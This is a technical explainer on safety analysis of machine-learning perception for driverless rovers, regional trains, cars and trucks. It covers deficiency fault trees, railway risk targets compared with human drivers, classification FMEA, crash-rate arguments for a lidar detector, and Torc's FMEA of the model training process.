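A simplified, invented example shows how this works. Suppose the rover drives at up to 4 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It then needs 6 m to stop, but its ultrasonic sensors reach only 4 m. Sensor fusion passes on a pedestrian if either the camera or the ultrasonic sensors report one. The tree for a collision with a pedestrian looks like this:

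- Collision (OR)
  - K: the control unit does not apply the brakes
  - Sensor fusion reports no pedestrian in time (AND)
    - The camera detector reports none (OR)
      - C: the camera is broken
      - D: the detector misses a person in dark clothing in dim light (deficiency)
    - The ultrasonic sensors report none in time (OR)
      - U: a sensor is broken
      - R: the person is out of range when braking has to begin (deficiency)

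The minimal cut sets are {K}, {C, U}, {C, R}, {D, U}, and {D, R}. The rover seems well protected, because only a failure of the control unit can cause a collision by itself.

But the triggering condition for R is speed. At 4 m/s the rover has to start braking before the person is in ultrasonic range, so R is always true. The cut sets then shrink to K, C and D, each of which is enough alone to cause the top event. An analyst who only counts the events in each set would miss this.

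D is now a cut set with a single deficiency, which means that nothing protects the pedestrian if the detector fails in dim light. Engineers can respond in several ways:

| Remedy | Requirement | What must now happen together |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Stop the rover when the light is too dim for the detector | D, and the monitor does not notice the dim light |
| Second sensor | Add a radar that detects people at least 6 m away | D, and the radar misses the person |
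| Narrower operational design domain | Drive at no more than 3 m/s | D, and an ultrasonic sensor is broken |

The last remedy works because the rover needs only 3.75 m to stop from 3 m/s, which is within ultrasonic range.

Each remedy replaces a single event with a pair, which protects well only if the two events rarely coincide. A thick padded coat reflects ultrasound poorly, and if it is also dark, the camera may miss it in dim light. Both sensors could then miss the same coat at 3 m/s. The example tree has no entry for padded clothing, so its cut sets do not include this combination.

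The unintended stop needs its own fault tree. A phantom pedestrian from either the camera or the ultrasonic sensors is enough to stop the rover, because sensor fusion accepts a report from either source. Requiring both sources to agree would prevent most of these stops, but D alone would then cause a collision at any speed. Adding a radar also adds a source of phantoms. Engineers therefore have to check every remedy against both trees.

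### What the rover case left open

The practical advantages Zeller reports are that the method covers failures and insufficiencies in one model, that different experts can write the trees for different components, and that the cut sets show where a mitigation is missing. Zeller also concludes that the analysis can show that all risks have been mitigated, but a tree without probabilities can show only that every listed cause has a mitigation. It can't show whether the mitigation is sufficient, because that depends on how often the mitigation fails.

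The most important open question is how to estimate these probabilities. In 2023, Zeller wrote that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available and suggested Bayesian networks as a possible one. Quantifying a deficiency is difficult because its probability combines how often a condition occurs with how often the component fails under that condition. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 20 wears dark clothing in dim light, and that the detector misses 1 in 5 of these people. D then has a probability of 1% per pedestrian. The first figure depends on where and when the rover drives, the second comes from testing the detector, and both change if engineers redefine "dim".

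Zeller also questions whether a deficiency should always be a single element. If the insufficiency and the triggering condition were separate elements, an analyst could connect the dark padded coat to both sensors and so show the shared cause. But D would then appear in the cut sets as a pair, although the detector's weakness is permanent and only the condition has to occur.

Finding the hazards is also harder for a vehicle in an open environment, because different situations lead to different hazards and expose different deficiencies. A deficiency tree can have several top events, but this makes it more complex.

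Siemens does not appear to have published a method for quantifying deficiencies since then. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), which cites Zeller's method, takes the Bayesian approach. Without quantified deficiencies, the rover's fault tree can lead to a requirement for a radar or a speed limit, but not to a permitted miss rate for the pedestrian detector.

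### The safe.trAIn project

Zeller planned to use deficiency trees next in safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned because of late test data and work on a standard. Driverless metros have run for years on closed tracks, but regional trains run in the open, where they may meet people, fallen trees or landslides.

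The project covered two tasks, detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the train. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from Siemens Mobility by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes separate detectors for the track, for people and for large obstacles, with a fusion step that combines dissimilar sources. The partners planned to test the system in simulation because test runs in normal rail traffic are difficult to arrange. They aimed for a safety case that showed how the argument would work, not a complete one.

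A deficiency tree would fit this design well. Suppose a person is standing on the track. The train fails to react if the person detector misses them, or if the track detector puts the track in the wrong place, so that the person appears to be beside it. An OR gate joins the two deficiencies, so each is a single-event cut set unless another source covers it. If the whole function may fail for 1% of people, the two detectors have to share that 1%, for example at about 0.5% each.

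The published safety argument, described in Zeller and Schnitzer's *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), instead uses a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", ranging from inaccurate labels to changes in the data after the train enters service. The team breaks each concern down for the particular use, sets checkable requirements, and collects evidence during development. The summary contains no deficiency tree and no probability for a deficiency.

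*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates the method with the track detector, which marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The paper discusses inaccurate labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness. Each can make the detector worse, but the effect on the train is hard to calculate. A detector could label 99% of pixels correctly and still follow the wrong branch at a set of points.

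Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge this difficulty. Checkable requirements usually need thresholds, but it may be unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole system, so they rely on a team of experts to set the thresholds. The thresholds for the learned model are therefore not calculated from the target for the train.

The project also found no sufficient way to demonstrate that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones, or that the model is reliable in rare situations. It did not address uncertainty in the model's outputs or apply existing methods for detecting changes in the data during service. Rare situations matter most for a deficiency tree, because an analyst cannot include a triggering condition that nobody has identified.

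Besides the safety argument, the project published a development process and contributed to standards. As part of the project, the German engineering association VDE started two specifications, one on terminology and one on describing operational design domains for railways.

### Disputed targets

European law gives engineers three ways to show that the risk from a new railway system is acceptable. They can follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain why all three are difficult to apply to such trains. No generally accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are too different to serve as a comparison because their tracks are protected. That leaves an explicit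 estimate or a comparison with human drivers.

The German project ATO-RISK made an explicit estimate, using a method that Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius. They lacked the data for a full probability calculation, so they used a matrix that grades accidents by type and is biased towards the more severe credible outcome. They then checked the results against a separate analysis of human reliability.

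Thomas and Conrad report that this work led to safety integrity levels for selected driving functions, starting at SIL 1 and reaching SIL 3 in exceptional cases. The scale runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Under the general industrial standard IEC 61508, a function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and each further level is ten times stricter. The safe.trAIn project extended the analysis and arrived at a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning the system may fail 1 in every 100 times it has to act.

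### How well do human drivers perform?

A comparison with drivers requires knowing how many collisions they prevent. Railways record collisions but rarely record the obstacles that trains stopped for in time. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number prevented by assuming that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves. Under that assumption, the accident rate in those conditions equals the rate at which obstacles appear, and the difference between it and a lower rate on straight track in daylight shows how many collisions drivers avoid there.

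The data cover 611 accidents from one European region. The last column of the table shows each condition's share of accidents divided by its share of train running.

| Condition | Share of running | Share of accidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, straight | 41.55% | 33.72% | 0.81 |
| Day, curve | 26.82% | 28.64% | 1.07 |
| Night, straight | 19.22% | 22.09% | 1.15 |
| Night, curve | 12.41% | 15.55% | 1.25 |

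The last three rows together have a ratio of 1.13. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − 0.81 / 1.13,

or about 28%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. Because good visibility accounts for only 41.55% of running, drivers avoid about 12% of collisions overall.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If drivers actually stop in time for a fifth of the obstacles at night and in curves, the same data imply that they avoid 43% of collisions in good visibility and 29% overall. This assumption is plausible, because the study counts track as curved if its radius is below 10 km. Track with a 10 km radius curves only 8 m to the side over 400 m, so on an open plain a driver could easily see along it.

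An error in the other direction is also possible. Wild animals are among the obstacles hit most often, and many are more active after dark. If obstacles are 20% more common in poor visibility, drivers avoid only 14% of collisions in good visibility. Under the study's assumptions, the three ratios for poor visibility should be equal, but they rise from 1.07 to 1.25. With 611 accidents, the rise could be due to chance.

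Lahneche and colleagues recognise that their assumptions need checking. They also point out that a driver who brakes too late still reduces the speed of the impact, which a count of avoided collisions does not measure. Four of the six authors work at Futurail, which develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark.

### How the reference changes the requirement

The targets use different units, so comparing them requires an estimate of how often obstacles appear. The region had 921 recorded accidents in 25 months, including those without usable locations, and about 700 train trips a day. If each trip lasted 1.5 hours, as Lahneche and colleagues assume, there was one accident in about 870 hours of train travel, though some were minor, such as a thrown stone.

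The table below assumes one dangerous obstacle in 1,000 hours of running, and counts every failure to stop for one as a dangerous failure.

| Reference | Obstacles for which the train may fail to stop |
|---|---|
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 |
| safe.trAIn target | 1 in 100 |
| Human drivers, good visibility | 72 in 100 |
| Human drivers, all conditions | 88 in 100 |

The strictest and loosest requirements differ by a factor of almost 9,000. SIL 1 and the safe.trAIn target agree only because of the assumed obstacle frequency. With one obstacle in 100 hours, SIL 1 would permit 1 failure in 1,000. Thomas and Conrad list obstacle frequency among the unresolved issues.

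They also mention a human error probability of 1 in 1,000 per hour, which they say would lead to a comparatively strict target. But if an obstacle appears only once in 1,000 hours, a train that detected nothing would meet this limit. The target is strict only if the probability applies to each obstacle rather than to each hour. It would then allow a tenth as many failures as the safe.trAIn target.

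Engineers have to design the system differently for each target. If the target is 1 missed obstacle in 100, two channels that each miss 1 in 10 would be enough if their misses were independent. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) assumes this independence for driverless freight trains. If the target is 1 in 10,000, each channel could miss no more than 1 in 100. A single channel might meet a target based on the collisions that drivers avoid.

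However, the human figures do not translate directly into a miss rate, because a driver may see an obstacle clearly and still be unable to stop. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) lists German field experiments in which drivers typically noticed a person at 240 m by day and at less than 60 m at night. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² after a two-second delay can stop within 240 m from 72 km/h and within 60 m from about 33 km/h, but it needs almost 1.1 km from 160 km/h.

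A comparison with drivers could therefore produce a requirement on distance, such as detecting a person at 240 m by day. A camera could meet this requirement even on a train travelling too fast to stop in time. Conversely, no perception system could meet the 1% target if a "demand" includes a person who steps onto the track 50 m ahead of a fast train. Engineers have to define which obstacles count before they can use either target.

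Tagiew and Balaji, who work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, also published new measurements. In two simulators, 43 qualified train drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, which usually appeared about 800 m ahead. The dataset contains 711 reactions at speeds of up to 160 km/h. But neither the project report nor the cleaned data show how many cubes the drivers missed. Tagiew and Balaji suggest working out the probability of a miss from the raw data, which are also in the dataset, or from further experiments. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, whereas real obstacles are rare and unexpected.

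### Narrowing the task

Restricting where and how the train runs can also make the requirement achievable. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German rail digitalisation programme, does this in its AutomatedTrain project, which covers shunting and parking runs without passengers at up to 40 km/h. A European train control system keeps the trains apart, so object detection does not have to prevent collisions between them. With the braking figures above, the train needs about 84 m to stop from 40 km/h, less than a tenth of the distance it needs from 160 km/h.

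RemODtrAIn, a later project that builds on safe.trAIn, runs trains by remote control in depots and uses AI obstacle detection only as a support system, as Railways Africa reported in *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025). In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the AI's failure to detect an obstacle with the operator's failure to see it. If the operator relies on the same camera as the AI, a dirty lens could cause both failures.

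## Automated driving: an FMEA of perception errors

In the rover's fault tree, a detector that misses people in dim light is a single entry, but the danger of such an error depends on what the vehicle does next. *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) accounts for this with a classification FMEA, which treats each way of confusing two kinds of object as a failure mode and rates it by how it changes the car's behaviour. The lane-centring study also listed false markings as a failure mode but did not rate them. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies FMEA to the training process instead.

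### The steps of a classification FMEA

Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of lecture slides, outlines the method. In practice it comes to four steps:

1. The analysts list the object classes and group them into broader ones. For example, pedestrians and cyclists are both vulnerable road users.
2. They draw up a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer the component can give. Every cell with a wrong or vague answer is a failure mode.
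3. For each failure mode, they look up what the car would do in the driving policy, the rules by which it chooses its behaviour. They compare this with what it would do if it had the right answer.
4. They rate the difference twice, once for added risk and once for lost progress, such as a needless stop.

The broader classes allow the component to indicate uncertainty. For a real pedestrian, it may output "pedestrian", "pedestrian or cyclist", or "possibly just road". It may also make a confident error and output "road" or "cyclist". A vague output, unlike a confident error, gives the car a chance to take an action that is safe in either case.

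*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains the safety rating, called incurred severity, as the worst-case severity of the action the car takes minus the worst-case severity of the action it would take with correct perception. The 2019 paper's case study applies this rating to road users. Recognising a pedestrian correctly has an incurred severity of zero, while mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is likely to have a positive one if the car behaves less cautiously towards cyclists.

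### A cyclist taken for a pedestrian

An invented example shows how analysts would fill in one row. A car is waiting to turn across a path and needs 3 seconds to clear it. Its driving policy assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s and cyclists at up to 6 m/s. The car therefore turns if a pedestrian is more than 6 m away or a cyclist more than 18 m away. A cyclist 10 m away is approaching at 5 m/s, but the detector reports a pedestrian. Severity ratings follow ISO 26262, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).

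| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| True class | Cyclist |
| Reported class | Pedestrian |
| Action with the reported class | Turn now |
| Action with the true class | Wait |
| Worst effect of turning | The cyclist arrives after 2 seconds and hits the car or is run over (S3) |
| Worst effect of waiting | None (S0) |
| Incurred severity | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Lost progress | None |

If the detector instead mistakes a pedestrian 10 m away for a cyclist, the error is harmless here, because the car only waits a few seconds longer than necessary. But the same error could be fatal at a crossing where the driving policy gives way to waiting pedestrians but not to cyclists. Analysts therefore need to rate each pair of classes separately for each situation.

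The ratings also change with the driving policy. If the car assumed that anyone on the path might move at 6 m/s, the incurred severity in the table would fall to zero without any improvement in the detector, but the car would wait longer for pedestrians.

Two entries in the row are open to question. Severity grades are ranks, so the step from S0 to S1 need not be as large as the step from S2 to S3, and subtracting them has the same weakness as multiplying ratings into a risk priority number. People may also disagree about the true class, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle is a cyclist, and Czarnecki notes that settling a label may take as many as six independent votes.

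### From ratings to requirements

Hoss and colleagues point out that a valid risk calculation requires the frequency of each scene in real traffic as well as a severity rating. The 2019 case study did not establish these frequencies.

In the invented example, suppose that on 1 turn in 100 a cyclist is close enough to be hit but far enough away that the policy would let the car go if the detector reported a pedestrian, and that the limit for collisions caused by this confusion is 1 turn in 100,000. If every such confusion ends in a collision, the detector may mistake at most 1 cyclist in 1,000 for a pedestrian. The opposite confusion only delays the car, so the manufacturer might tolerate it for 1 pedestrian in 20, although an overall accuracy figure would count both mistakes equally.

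The analysis also suggests a way to meet the requirement. A detector that mistakes 1 cyclist in 50 for a pedestrian has an error rate 20 times the limit. It would meet the limit if it output "pedestrian or cyclist" in 95% of those cases and the car then waited. The detector would only have to get better at flagging cases where it can't tell the two apart. It would probably also give the less specific output for some obvious pedestrians, and the column for lost progress would record the resulting delays.

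Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) found in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that the distance between two classes in the hierarchy captures the severity of confusing them only to a limited degree. Rating by distance alone, without considering the driving policy, would give both errors in the example the same severity, although mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian and mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist are not equally dangerous.

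Requiring a known driving policy is a practical obstacle, because policies change during development and suppliers may keep them secret. Hoss and colleagues describe a later proposal from Salay's group that replaces the policy with responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving. The rules define a set of safe actions for any arrangement of road users. If an action is safe under these rules in the perceived scene but not in the real one, the perception error is potentially dangerous, whichever planner the car uses. The proposal also handles uncertainty. If the car is 95% confident that a pedestrian is between 29 and 31 m away, it may take only actions that are safe for every distance in that range.

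The 2019 method covers errors in classifying objects. Extending its severity rating to objects that the car misses or mislocates remained future work. Czarnecki proposes related methods for object detection and for measurements such as distance. Deliberate attacks need separate treatment because an attacker can use a few stickers to make a rare misclassification common at a chosen spot. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) propose a workflow that combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with a threat analysis.

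### Equal recall, different risk

Recall doesn't measure how dangerous each miss is, even when there is only one class. In the next invented example, three detectors each face 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are near the car's path and 800 are distant. A miss leads to a collision in 1 case in 100 for pedestrians near the path and 1 in 10,000 for distant ones. The rate is lower for distant pedestrians because the car usually has time to detect them later.

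| Detector | Near pedestrians missed | Distant pedestrians missed | Recall | Collisions per 100,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0.95 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 48 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| C | 25 | 5 | 0.97 | 25 |

Detectors A and B have the same recall, but A causes 16 times as many collisions. Detector C has the best recall and causes ten times as many collisions as B. A requirement of "recall of at least 0.96" would select C and reject B.

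A detector could meet a target of at most 3 collisions per 100,000 pedestrians by, for example, missing at most 1% of near pedestrians and at most 12.5% of distant ones. At both limits, its recall would be only 0.898, but it would still be safer than detector C. Czarnecki gives a sample requirement that covers only near pedestrians. It calls for detecting those on the roadway within 10 m, in at most half a second and to within half a metre, with at most a 1 in a billion probability of a miss. Czarnecki does not derive the 1 in a billion figure in the slides.

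Distance is only a rough guide to danger, since a pedestrian 5 m away behind a barrier matters less than one 40 m ahead in the lane. Hoss and colleagues describe a simple scheme that treats a fixed fraction of the errors in each part of the field of view as dangerous. It requires no knowledge of the planner, but someone has to choose the fractions. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) instead counts an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, making the car brake hard unnecessarily or omit a necessary emergency manoeuvre. A phantom car in the next lane may not be safety-relevant by this criterion, because it may not affect that decision.

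### From a crash rate to missed frames

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) starts from the crash, whereas a classification FMEA starts from the perception error. It criticizes existing safety cases for making claims about the whole car and about its components without connecting them. In one template, a sample claim about the car is that it has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a sample claim about a component is that it identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the component's performance affects the crash rate.

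Their link is the hazardous misperception pattern, which has two parts. One is a scenario in which some wrong behaviour by the car would cause a crash, such as waiting to turn left in front of oncoming traffic. The other is the set of perception errors that would produce that behaviour, such as missing the oncoming car for long enough to start the turn. For each pattern,

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error sequence, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both).

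The risk summed over all patterns, plus a remainder for crashes that fit none of them, must stay within the risk budget for perception. Engineers can therefore move risk from one pattern to another. The patterns must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice.

Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the remainder by starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on crashes by human drivers apply to automated cars. The assumption is doubtful for perception, because a detector makes mistakes that no driver would.

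Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector. Engineers split it by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded streets, and then calculate how often single-frame errors produce a dangerous sequence. The formula for this step can differ between conditions. Rain may affect each frame differently, so that the errors are nearly independent, whereas a car with a reflective surface that makes it hard to detect stays hard to detect in every frame.

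The result is a risk-weighted metric for each scenario and condition, which counts only errors that are part of a dangerous pattern. Retraining the detector requires new measurements, but the rest of the argument can stay the same.

### A stopped car ahead

The case study applies this to PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects from laser scans. The car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small city, in clear summer daylight, and approaches a stationary vehicle. If the network fails to detect the vehicle for too long, the car stops braking and hits it.

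Salay and colleagues combined simple physics with simulation to find the shortest dangerous interruption in braking. In the worst case, the car is 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle and accelerates instead of braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. The tracker, which follows objects over time, drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause this interruption. A normal stop takes at most 55 frames.

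The team measured only how often the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead. It then used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for that rate to calculate the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, with the binomial formula that Pai used for the aircraft.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
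| Upper limit on P(14 or more misses) | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Weighting the probabilities by the shares gives a limit of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. The team assumed one approach every 500 m, so the limit equals one crash in about 5,000 km, or 125 hours of driving at 40 km/h. For comparison, Hoss and colleagues cite a proposal that perception should run for 10 million hours between failures that could lead to unsafe behaviour.

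The figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. With the measured miss rates instead of their upper limits, the same formula gives one crash in roughly 850,000 km. Most of the gap comes from the crowded scenes, where the team tested only 67 frames and the miss rate is therefore very uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, these scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the overall limit would have fallen almost ninefold with no change to the detector.

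The small sample also makes the confidence limit unreliable. A miss rate of 0.045 in 67 frames means three misses, too few for the normal approximation that the team used. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit at about 0.154 instead of 0.110, which raises the overall crash limit by a factor of about 16.

The case study derives a crash rate from measured misses, but Salay and colleagues intend the argument to work in reverse too, from a target crash rate to a limit on misses. If the target were one such crash in 10 million km, the detector could miss the vehicle ahead in at most about 4.2% of frames. PointPillars, with a measured miss rate of 5.2%, would not meet that limit.

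This limit depends on the tracker, which need not be a learned component. If the tracker stopped tracking an object after five misses instead of nine, ten misses would be enough to cause a crash. The calculated probability for uncrowded scenes would then increase almost 300-fold, so a change to the tracker can invalidate the detector's requirement.

### The assumptions behind the figure

Several of the case study's assumptions are cautious. It counts every sequence with 14 misses as a crash, although two separate groups of nine would be harmless. If the misses were independent, the tracker would hardly ever lose the vehicle. At a miss rate of 0.067, nine misses in a row would occur on roughly 1 approach in 800 million, whereas the team's formula gives a crash on 1 uncrowded approach in 87,000.

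But assuming that misses are independent could understate the risk. Salay and colleagues say that the assumption suits typical cars, and that a detector which misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. If the detector kept missing 1 in 10,000 stopped vehicles, perhaps trailers with odd loads, those misses alone would cause as many crashes as the whole calculation allows. As in the aircraft case, the average miss rate would barely change, and a test on 1,546 frames would probably not include such a vehicle. Whether the cautious assumptions outweigh this one depends on how long real runs of misses last, which the study did not measure.

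The argument also requires that the rest of the car works as designed and that the car judges a detected vehicle's position and speed correctly. The test frames must resemble the frames encountered in use, and the list of dangerous error sequences must be complete. Salay and colleagues say that strong evidence of completeness may require fault tree analysis or FMEA, and name the classification FMEA as one option. The FMEA can thus identify the dangerous errors, and the safety case then limits how often they may occur.

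Two members of the team, Czarnecki and Kuwajima, later gave sequences of errors a larger role. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) classifies these sequences into patterns and adapts fault trees so that a pattern can be a node. A basic event could then be "misses the car ahead in 14 of 55 frames", which describes the actual danger more closely than "misses the car ahead".

### Components without a safety rating

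Engineers are likely to use such methods only on components they consider relevant to safety. ISO 26262 rates hazards below integrity level A as QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm (2026) argue that perception components with this rating can still cause hazards.

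The paper refers to case studies but works through only one. In it, a car offers hands-off driving on motorways, though the driver must still supervise it. A learned component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In the failure scenario, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the component places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer to let go of the wheel. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

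The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates this as severity S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), exposure E2 (low probability) and controllability C2 (normally controllable). These ratings give QM, which means no integrity level, so the component has no safety requirements. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault. As Abbaspour and colleagues read it, engineers must assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation, so this hazard still needs a risk assessment.

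This supports the claim that a component rated QM can still cause harm. Under the rating table, even a life-threatening hazard can be rated QM if the situation is rare and a driver can normally control it. The rating also depends on the exposure estimate. The hands-off hazard would have level A with medium instead of low exposure, and level B with high exposure.

Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion, but do not show, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they derive further requirements on that basis. A proper assessment would require knowing how often the component confuses the two roads, how often drivers accept the offer, and how often they fail to correct the steering.

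The derived requirements, which the team presents as a proof of concept, are not based on such figures either. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the limit of one false classification makes the 99% requirement redundant.

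The paper's example of a safety target is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the target is met only if at most 1 in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event. The paper gives no evidence on that proportion. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to measure the risk by testing and to tighten the thresholds if it is too high.

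*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the approach behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system. The approach covers performance limitations and incomplete specifications as well as hardware and software faults. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, so analysts cannot rely on a supervising driver to justify a low rating.

A classification FMEA would rate the severity of each error separately, which the hands-off requirements do not do. Mistaking an ordinary road for a motorway has an incurred severity of 2, because the car offers a function that it should withhold. Mistaking a motorway for an ordinary road only reduces the driver's comfort. Abbaspour and colleagues advise developers to prioritize avoiding the dangerous error, but their 99% limit applies equally to both errors.

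## A trucking company's FMEA of the training process

A classification FMEA identifies the perception errors that would endanger people, but not which part of the development process to change. The machine learning FMEA (ML FMEA) covers that process, from the first request for data to monitoring the deployed model. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, published it in April 2025 with Bodo Seifert of the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Seifert had worked with the Torc team until about 2024, so his co-authorship does not amount to an outside assessor's approval.

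### From the model to the process

The ML FMEA is based on the process FMEA used in manufacturing, in which analysts list how each step in making a product could go wrong. On an assembly line, for example, a worker might leave a wheel bolt too loose because the wrench is out of adjustment, and the remedy might be to check the wrench every morning. Torc treats training a model as this kind of process and the model as its product.

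One reason for the change is that models are opaque. An engineer cannot inspect a neural network and find the internal value that will make it miss a pedestrian, but can read the labelling instructions and notice that they are incomplete. Torc also describes machine learning as non-deterministic, but this is a weaker reason because a frozen model is deterministic.

The other reason is a gap in the standards. ISO 21448 calls for an analysis of the training process, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists FMEA "at the process level" as a method, but Torc found little guidance in either on how to do the analysis.

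Krzysztof Pennar, a safety engineer at the company, said in Torc's June 2025 online presentation, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, that analysts often write "improve the training data" as the remedy when a perception component fails. If the images are fine but the labels are systematically wrong, he argued, collecting more images would not help.

The comparison with a factory has limits. A worn tool spoils some of the parts a factory makes, but a training process produces one model, which the company copies to every truck, so any flaw in the model is in every truck. Factory inspectors can also measure each part against a drawing, but no drawing specifies what the values inside a neural network should be.

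### The eleven steps

Torc divides the process into eleven steps and lists several possible failures for each, with at least one control for every failure. The table gives one example per step.

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | A late request yields data from the wrong season | State the place, season, weather and time of day |
| 2. Collect data | The data lack rare situations | Sample a diverse and representative range |
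| 3. Ingest data | Sensor messages get lost on the way to storage | Resend them and compare with other sensors |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt files go unnoticed | Check the structure of each file automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the data | Follow a standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits the training data too closely | Train and test on several different subsets |
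| 7. Tune model | The training settings are poor | Search the possible settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single score | Use several scores and study the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | The truck's computer has too little memory | Check the model's needs before each release |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
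| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitor changes in data and safety indicators |

Validation comes after deployment because "deploy" here means moving the model from the cloud to the computer it will run on. The team then validates the model before using it on the road. Torc also advises against letting the model keep learning in service, because nobody would have tested what it learned.

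Some of the published controls do not address the failures they are listed for. For "inadequate feature engineering", meaning that the team prepared the wrong inputs for the model, the control is to document all transformations of the data. Documentation helps someone find the mistake later but does not prevent it. For choosing the wrong algorithm, the paper's control is to optimise the settings of the algorithm already chosen. The Torc slides have better controls, such as comparing several models on the same data.

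The 2025 process has no separate step for labelling, although a supervised model learns whatever its labels specify. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing the "ground truth", the answers developers treat as correct. It also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. A team that skipped Step Zero could complete the table without knowing which errors are dangerous.

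### The template

Torc published the table as a template that anyone can download and change. It has four columns filled in: the step, the failure mode, the possible causes and the current best practice or control. Users add the effect on the larger system, the three ratings, the recommended actions and the person responsible. Torc keeps the risk priority number, although the car industry's handbook has dropped it.

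The template also uses guide words, as the underwater vehicle's HAZOP did. For preprocessing, the guide word "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data processing". The cause is poor handling of missing values, and the control is a standard cleaning procedure.

This row is too general to be a requirement. Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, define a failure mode as a failure to meet a stated requirement, and consider any other failure mode invalid or badly defined. By that rule, "insufficient data processing" is a usable failure mode only after someone has specified what counts as sufficient.

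### Three rows and their requirements

The next table applies the method to an invented pedestrian detector for a motorway truck. The failure modes and controls for data collection and evaluation follow Torc's paper. The labelling row builds on Pennar's remark about systematic errors and uses a control that Torc lists under preprocessing. The detailed causes, the effects and all the ratings are invented.

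| Column | Data collection | Labelling | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The training set is incomplete | The labels omit some people | The test result is too good |
| Cause | Most drives took place by day | The instructions mention only people who stand or walk | Training and test images come from the same drives |
| Effect | The truck hits someone on the hard shoulder at night | The truck hits someone kneeling to change a tyre | The company releases an unsafe detector |
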